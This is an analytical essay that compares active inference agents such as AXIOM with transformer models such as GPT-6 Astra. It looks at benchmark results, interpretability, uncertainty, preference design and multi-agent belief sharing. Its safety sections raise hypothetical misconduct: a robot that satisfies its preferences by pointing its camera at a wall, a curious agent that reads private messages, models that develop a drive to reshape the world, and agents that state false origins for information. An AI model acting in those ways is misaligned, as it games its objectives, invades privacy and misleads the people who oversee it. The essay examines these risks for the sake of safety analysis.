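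### Harder problems than Gameworld

AXIOM's developers acknowledged that they had built in its assumptions about objects by hand. They left for future work an agent that could discover such assumptions itself, which they thought would make it possible to tackle Atari and Minecraft. They had tested AXIOM only on simple objects such as single-coloured polygons.

Other researchers' active inference agents can solve standard reinforcement learning benchmarks and often perform about as well as classical algorithms, according to the survey of earlier work in *Distributional Active Inference* (2026). Most of these agents still have to learn a model of the world and plan with it explicitly, which takes a lot of computation. Matching classical algorithms is also much less than VERSES promised OpenAI in 2023.

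Active inference is still tested on small problems. In October 2026, *JAXbounce* introduced a Pong-like game with continuous controls to take active inference "beyond low dimensional environments". Deep reinforcement learning was already playing Atari games from raw pixels in 2013.

### Transformers since the interview

When Smith interviewed Friston, there was good evidence that language models were poor at what active inference is supposed to do well. Three months earlier, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* had described games that most people could beat but that were hard for AI systems. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the full benchmark came out in 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, as Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. VERSES was working on the same benchmark that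 February, but it closed its AI research in June.

In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for it, depending on what the model could remember. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry only the notes it chose to write from one move to the next, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. With that added memory, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting.

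In the set-up with the fuller memory, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this respect. Astra's notes recorded objects, positions and rules in a compact shorthand, much like the models AXIOM builds, except that nobody had designed the categories for Astra.

Other results support this. In *Import AI 469*, Clark (2026), who co-founded Anthropic, describes DiG-bench, a set of 70 games with hidden rules in which Anthropic's model Fable showed "some creative intuition". According to ARC Prize (2026), one of the winning entries in a 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition ran an open 27-billion-parameter language model on local hardware, and its makers found that hand-crafted tools made it worse. By contrast, setting the interaction distance by hand helped AXIOM, but its engineers knew in advance which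 games it would play.

The forecast that transformers would soon hit a limit has held up poorly, at least for this kind of problem. The narrower doubt, that predicting text would not be enough, is still defensible, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. But that does little to support active inference, because reinforcement learning is its main rival. VERSES' complaint that models stop learning after training has held up better. Astra adapted by remembering, without any retraining, and its score fell by more than a third when it had to rely on its own notes.

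ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure how often a model states falsehoods. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures for Astra on other tests, including 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems but only 41.4% on AutomationBench. Language models could clearly be more dependable, but we don't know from its game experiments whether AXIOM would make them so, because none paired it with a language model.

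### Little data and broad ability

AXIOM and Astra are efficient in different senses. AXIOM started each game with no experience of any game, and its 10,000 steps were its only data. Astra needed few actions to master a new game, but only after training on an enormous amount of other material. AXIOM therefore used far less data in total. But Astra's training is already done, so someone who wants to use it for a new task only has to wait for it to learn the task and pay to run it. Running it can be expensive. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, whereas AXIOM learned each game on a single graphics processor.

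AXIOM's approach is therefore most promising where data are scarce, hardware is limited and no large model has been trained on anything similar, as with an unusual sensor on a factory machine. AXIOM has shown much less breadth than Astra. It learned ten arcade games, one at a time, while Astra handles mathematics, programming, web browsing and office work with a single model.

### Does meaning need a body?

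The episode's claim about embodiment is partly a prediction about ability and partly a thesis about meaning. If the prediction was that a system without a body could not learn to handle unfamiliar environments, Astra has refuted it for simulated environments. A weaker version, that a system has to act and observe the results rather than only read, fits the evidence better. Astra solved ARC-AGI-3 by acting, and it was trained partly by acting and getting feedback.

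Test scores can't settle whether Astra's words mean anything to it. A defender of embodiment can say that Astra handles symbols skilfully without understanding them, but then the embodiment thesis no longer predicts what such systems will fail to do, and engineers can ignore it. AXIOM doesn't support the thesis either, since it has no body or language and its entire environment is a screen of 210 by 160 pixels.

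Robots are a better place to look for a practical advantage. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) argues that conventional methods work well in stable, narrowly defined settings, and that active inference suits machines whose conditions keep changing. A robot can't easily repeat a task a million times, so learning from little data would be more useful there than in a video game. That argument is conceptual, but VERSES's *Active Inference Research* lists a robotics system that outperformed others without any pre-training on Habitat, Meta's benchmark of simulated household tasks. Simulated houses are much easier to operate in than real ones, though, and the company lists this system separately from AXIOM.

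## Would active inference agents be safer and easier to explain?

An agent that can do less than Astra could still be the better choice for a warehouse or a hospital if people could see why it acts and keep it from doing harm. Supporters of active inference argue that people can read an active inference agent's model, that the agent measures its own uncertainty, and that anyone can check its goals. AXIOM supports the first claim, at least in simple games. There is much less evidence for the other two, and most of the advantage seems to come from using a small, labelled model rather than from active inference itself.

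### Reading the model

Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023) make the fullest case for explainability in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*. All of them, including Friston and René, worked at VERSES' research lab. They argue that the parts of a generative model carry explicit labels, so a person can read what each part contributes "directly off its structure". They write that, at one level, committing to such a model "dissolves the explainability problem".

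The paper also proposes an agent that can explain itself, using a model with three levels. The lowest level chooses actions. The middle level treats the lowest level's beliefs as data and directs attention, and the top level tracks where that attention is. A language model then puts the agent's beliefs into ordinary words. For example, a warehouse robot might report that it stopped because it estimated a 30% chance that someone was behind the shelf. The paper reports no experiments.

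AXIOM gives the idea some support. Its variables stand for the position, colour and shape of objects, so its developers could draw the future it predicted as a picture of the game. *AXIOM* (2025) also plots where on the screen the agent predicted it would gain or lose points. In Impact, a game that resembles Breakout, a cluster of predicted losses lies along the bottom, where the player misses the ball.

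This readability helped the developers fix AXIOM when colour changes lowered its performance. They knew which part of the model identified objects, so they could make that part use only shape, and performance recovered. It would be hard to repair a neural network so directly.

People can interpret AXIOM because its engineers listed the properties of its objects beforehand. Nobody could write such a list for insurance fraud or a legal dispute. An agent that learned its own categories in those areas might create "component 214", with a typical value for each of 300 measurements, and somebody would have to work out what it stood for.

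Researchers already do this sort of work on neural networks. *Adaptive Activation Cancellation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites findings that specific neurons hold factual associations, and that a language model's internal activity represents truth in a fairly simple way. Researchers can therefore partly interpret neural networks, and a generative model with categories of its own would still be somewhat opaque.

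Active inference doesn't specify what the generative model should be built from. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024), which is favourable to the theory, concedes that the theory doesn't specify which representations highly intelligent behaviour needs. An engineer could use a large neural network, and the agent would then be as hard to interpret as any other agent built on one. Its spoken explanations would also be harder to trust. A language model can give a fluent account that doesn't match the underlying beliefs, and an auditor can only catch the mismatch if those beliefs are readable.

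### Uncertainty and hallucinations

According to Eye On A.I., explicit uncertainty can reduce hallucinations in high-stakes work. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft advice, and an active inference layer beneath it assigns probabilities to possible diagnoses. If the draft states that the patient has pneumonia but the layer puts the probability at 55%, the software could hold the draft back. The layer could also work out which test would most reduce the doctors' uncertainty.

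But the layer, like the robot with the worn-out sensor, can be overconfident if its model is wrong. Suppose it starts with even odds on whether two drugs are safe together, then finds three reports that they are. Each report is 80% reliable, so a report of safety is four times as likely if the drugs are safe together as if they aren't. If the layer treats the reports as independent, the odds of safety become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64:1, a probability of 98.5%. But if all three copied one source, they should count as one report, and the probability should be 80%. The layer would have calculated correctly from a false assumption, and the doctor couldn't tell from its answer.

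An agent can allow for copying if its model includes the possibility. With a 50% chance that the reports share one source, three matching reports have a probability of 0.656 if the combination is safe and 0.104 if it isn't, which makes the probability that it is safe 86%. An explicit model has an advantage here, because an inspector who thinks to check for the assumption of independence can find it and correct it.

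No one seems to have published a measurement of whether an active inference layer reduces hallucinations in a language model, but other methods have been tested. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, retrained a small part of one layer inside a language model and cut hallucinations by about 30–40% on several sets of short questions. Their method relies on signals within the model about which questions it can and can't answer, so language models already contain some usable information about their own uncertainty.

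Developers can also have a model consult documents or use a second model to check its answers. An active inference layer would have to beat these methods on the same questions. The test would also have to count refusals, since a system that always answers "I don't know" never hallucinates.

In *Predictive Minds* (2023), Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov use active inference to explain why language models hallucinate. They compare a model's training to overhearing conversations that jump every few minutes to another year and other speakers. Someone who learned about the world that way would find fantasy as real as the news. The model's own output also becomes part of its input, so it can treat something it made up as information it was given. They suggest presenting training documents in a more orderly context and marking which words are the model's and which are the user's. A developer could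 do both with an ordinary transformer.

### Who chooses the preferences?

An active inference agent's prior preferences are numbers in its model that an inspector can read. A reward function is just as easy to read, but a network trained on it may have learned to pursue something slightly different. This is less likely with an agent that scores every plan against its stated preferences.

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) defines harm to a person as surprise under that person's own model of how things should go. An aligned agent would learn this model and act in ways that fit it. The paper also argues that expected free energy, which scores an agent's plans, makes agents cautious. One way of writing this score includes a risk term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes the agent predicts and the outcomes it prefers. A plan scores badly if it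 gives a noticeable probability to an outcome that has a probability close to zero under the agent's preferences.

Suppose a delivery robot's preferences assign 0.90 to arriving on time, and the designer splits the remaining 0.10 between arriving late and hurting someone. The robot will see clearly how either route turns out, so only the risk term matters, and a lower value is better.

| Route | On time | Late | Someone hurt | Risk if the preference for injury is 0.0001 | Risk if it is 0.01 |
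|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 98% | 0% | 2% | 0.189 | 0.097 |
| Slow | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.154 | 0.185 |

With a preference of 0.0001 for injury, the robot takes the slow route. A designer might think 0.01 is also small enough to be safe, but with that value the robot takes the fast route, which has a 2% chance of hurting someone. A reinforcement learning engineer who sets the penalty for injury too low gets the same result.

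*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* calls active inference "a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making", but it also says that any reinforcement learning agent that meets the theory's assumptions behaves exactly like some active inference agent. So if such a reinforcement learning agent is dangerous, some active inference agent is dangerous in the same way.

*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) explains that designers usually have to specify an agent's preferences in advance, because these agents generally can't learn what they should do. Learning a person's model wouldn't be straightforward either, since what people expect differs from what they want. A commuter who expects every train to be late is surprised by a punctual one but isn't harmed by it. The definition of harm works only if the agent can distinguish the commuter's ideals from the commuter's other beliefs,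 and working out what people really want is already a central problem in AI alignment.

An agent can also satisfy a preference in the wrong way. For example, a robot that prefers camera images with no people in them could turn its camera to the wall. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, the interviewer Daniel Filan asked why someone who predicts seeing their hand around a cup doesn't just look at a picture of it. Kulveit answered that a static picture wouldn't fit the rest of the person's model, but that people might fall into such traps more often if convincing fakes were easy to make.

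Curiosity can be dangerous too, as AXIOM's collisions in Cross showed. An agent with access to a company's computers might read private messages for the information in them, and its designer would have to foresee this and assign a low preference to reading them.

Some experimental evidence suggests that preferences can serve as a safety check. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (2025) describes a simulated driving study that scored plans against stakeholders' preferences. Driving improved as the vehicles used the score more. But people broadly agree on what good driving looks like, so the result doesn't show how to find the right preferences for less familiar work.

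In the patent by Petersen and colleagues, a customer describes an agent in ordinary language, and translation software, which may be a language model, turns the description into lists of numbers the agent uses. An inspector would have to check the translation as well as the agent's preferences.

### Are language models already agents?

In an August 2025 conversation for VERSES's *Karl's Corner*, Friston said that language models aren't agents. He explained that an agent chooses between actions partly by what each would let it find out, so its model has to include the consequences of its actions. A language model can predict what comes next but doesn't control it. To be an agent, it would have to choose whom to listen to and "actually issue the prompts".

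This fits a chatbot waiting for a question better than it fits the systems developers now build from language models. A coding agent can work for hours from a single instruction, deciding which files to open, running tests and changing its plan when a test fails. Some agents write prompts for other copies of the model. A person still gives a coding agent its task, but engineers also chose AXIOM's games and rewards. Friston could reply that the agency belongs to the surrounding software, not the transformer. That may be right, but people who worry about safety have to consider the whole system.

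Kulveit and colleagues think language models already fit active inference, apart from one gap. Their outputs are actions, because people publish them, follow the plans in them and feed them into other programs. But at the time, the effects of those actions rarely found their way back into training. Kulveit and his co-authors expected developers to close the gap in some combination of these ways:

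- training new models on text that earlier models wrote;
- fine-tuning a model on its conversations with users;
- updating a model continuously while people use it.

They predicted that this would make models more self-aware. Someone watching a building through dozens of security cameras can tell which figure on the screens is them by waving a hand, and a model that sees the results of its actions should similarly be able to work out more easily what and where it is. They also predicted that models would develop a drive to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody had tried to build an agent.

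Kulveit told Filan that "the pure predictive state is unstable" and that some safety ideas took that state for granted. If he is right, nobody should rely on a language model being safe because it only predicts text. Filan objected that a language model already reads back every word it produces, which seems to close the loop between action and perception. Kulveit partly agreed, but he compared this to a short-term memory that is never stored. The model's deeper representation of cause and effect comes from training in which it did not act.

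The prediction about self-awareness is the more convincing of the two. Training on a fixed collection of text doesn't reward a model for making future text easier to predict, so it isn't clear where a drive to change the world would come from. The paper reports no experiment on this. Reinforcement learning updates a model on the results of its actions, but in that case the model's aim comes from the reward.

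Even so, the argument is a problem for anyone who presents active inference as a safe alternative, because if a language model can become a dangerous active inference agent, being one doesn't guarantee safety. Continuous updating, which closes the loop most tightly, also resembles a feature the podcast promotes as a strength of active inference. An agent that keeps learning after its safety tests may no longer behave as it did when tested.

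### Many small agents

VERSES' larger plan was for a network of agents instead of one powerful system. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a person in a dark room trying to identify an elephant by touching its tail, then its legs, then its trunk. Six people who each touch one part and tell the others will recognise it sooner, provided they all know what a trunk is. Artificial agents and people would pool what they know in the same way.

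Each message would include probabilities that convey the sender's uncertainty, along with labels for its origin and the part of the shared model it concerns. Agents would pay most attention to the messages they expected to learn most from. This design could help with safety because each agent could be small enough to inspect. Friston and his co-authors also argue that the network would have to protect its members' individuality, because it depends on them knowing different things.

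Such a network needs common standards. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, approved its Spatial Web standard on 28 May 2025. René chaired the working group, and the text is identical to a document supplied by the Spatial Web Foundation. The standard covers connections between drones, sensors, robots and AI software, credentials that control who may read or change data, and a contract language that people and machines can read. In *Spatial Web Standards Approval*, VERSES promised "interoperability, explainability, and governance" of software agents.

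Permissions are a useful safeguard, and could keep a delivery drone out of a hospital's airspace. But they would work equally well for an agent built on a language model, and a record of the drone's request to enter wouldn't show why the drone made it.

Sharing beliefs can also make a group confidently wrong. *Belief sharing* (Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2024), a paper by VERSES researchers, describes a simulation in which two agents had a slight belief that an object was in one of two places and couldn't gather evidence about it. The agents kept telling each other what they believed, and both grew more confident. In another simulation, four agents started with a strong false belief about where the object was. All of them eventually visited the place and saw nothing there, but the others' messages outweighed what they saw.

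Both problems disappeared when the agents shared only what their latest observations implied, not their earlier beliefs. In ordinary searches, though, these agents found the object about as often as those using the naive method, and both groups did better than agents that didn't communicate.

*Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference* (Wu, Imani and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact correction for robot teams. Suppose three robots start with a shared belief, at odds of 4:1, that a box is full, and none of them learns anything new. If they combine their beliefs by multiplying the odds, they get 64:1, as with the copied drug reports. If they combine them again, they get 262,144:1. The corrected method counts the shared belief once and adds only each robot's new evidence, so the odds stay at 4:1.

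The robots can also waste effort by all exploring the same place, since each expects to learn most there. Correcting how they combine beliefs afterwards doesn't help with that. Wu and his co-authors have each robot share what evidence it expects to collect, so the next robot can plan around it.

Their correction assumes that, given the true state of the world, one robot's observations don't depend on another's. Çatal and colleagues also treat the other agents as independent observers. Three robots that read the same faulty data feed would break that assumption. Stating a message's origin helps only if the sender also states where it got its information, and an agent that lies could state a false origin.

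Agreement about facts doesn't settle conflicts over goals either. Two robots can agree about where the last free charger is and both want it. Friston and colleagues expect shared goals to emerge from shared generative models, but that requires agents to share their preferences as well as their beliefs about the world. Somebody has to decide whose preferences those will be.

"Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles" acknowledges that its approach does not remove the dangers of biased data or existing hierarchies of power, which "narrowly technical means" can't resolve. It calls for a combination of social policies, regulation and ethical norms. Its timetable put shared intelligence eight years away and listed even a proof of principle as "aspirational".
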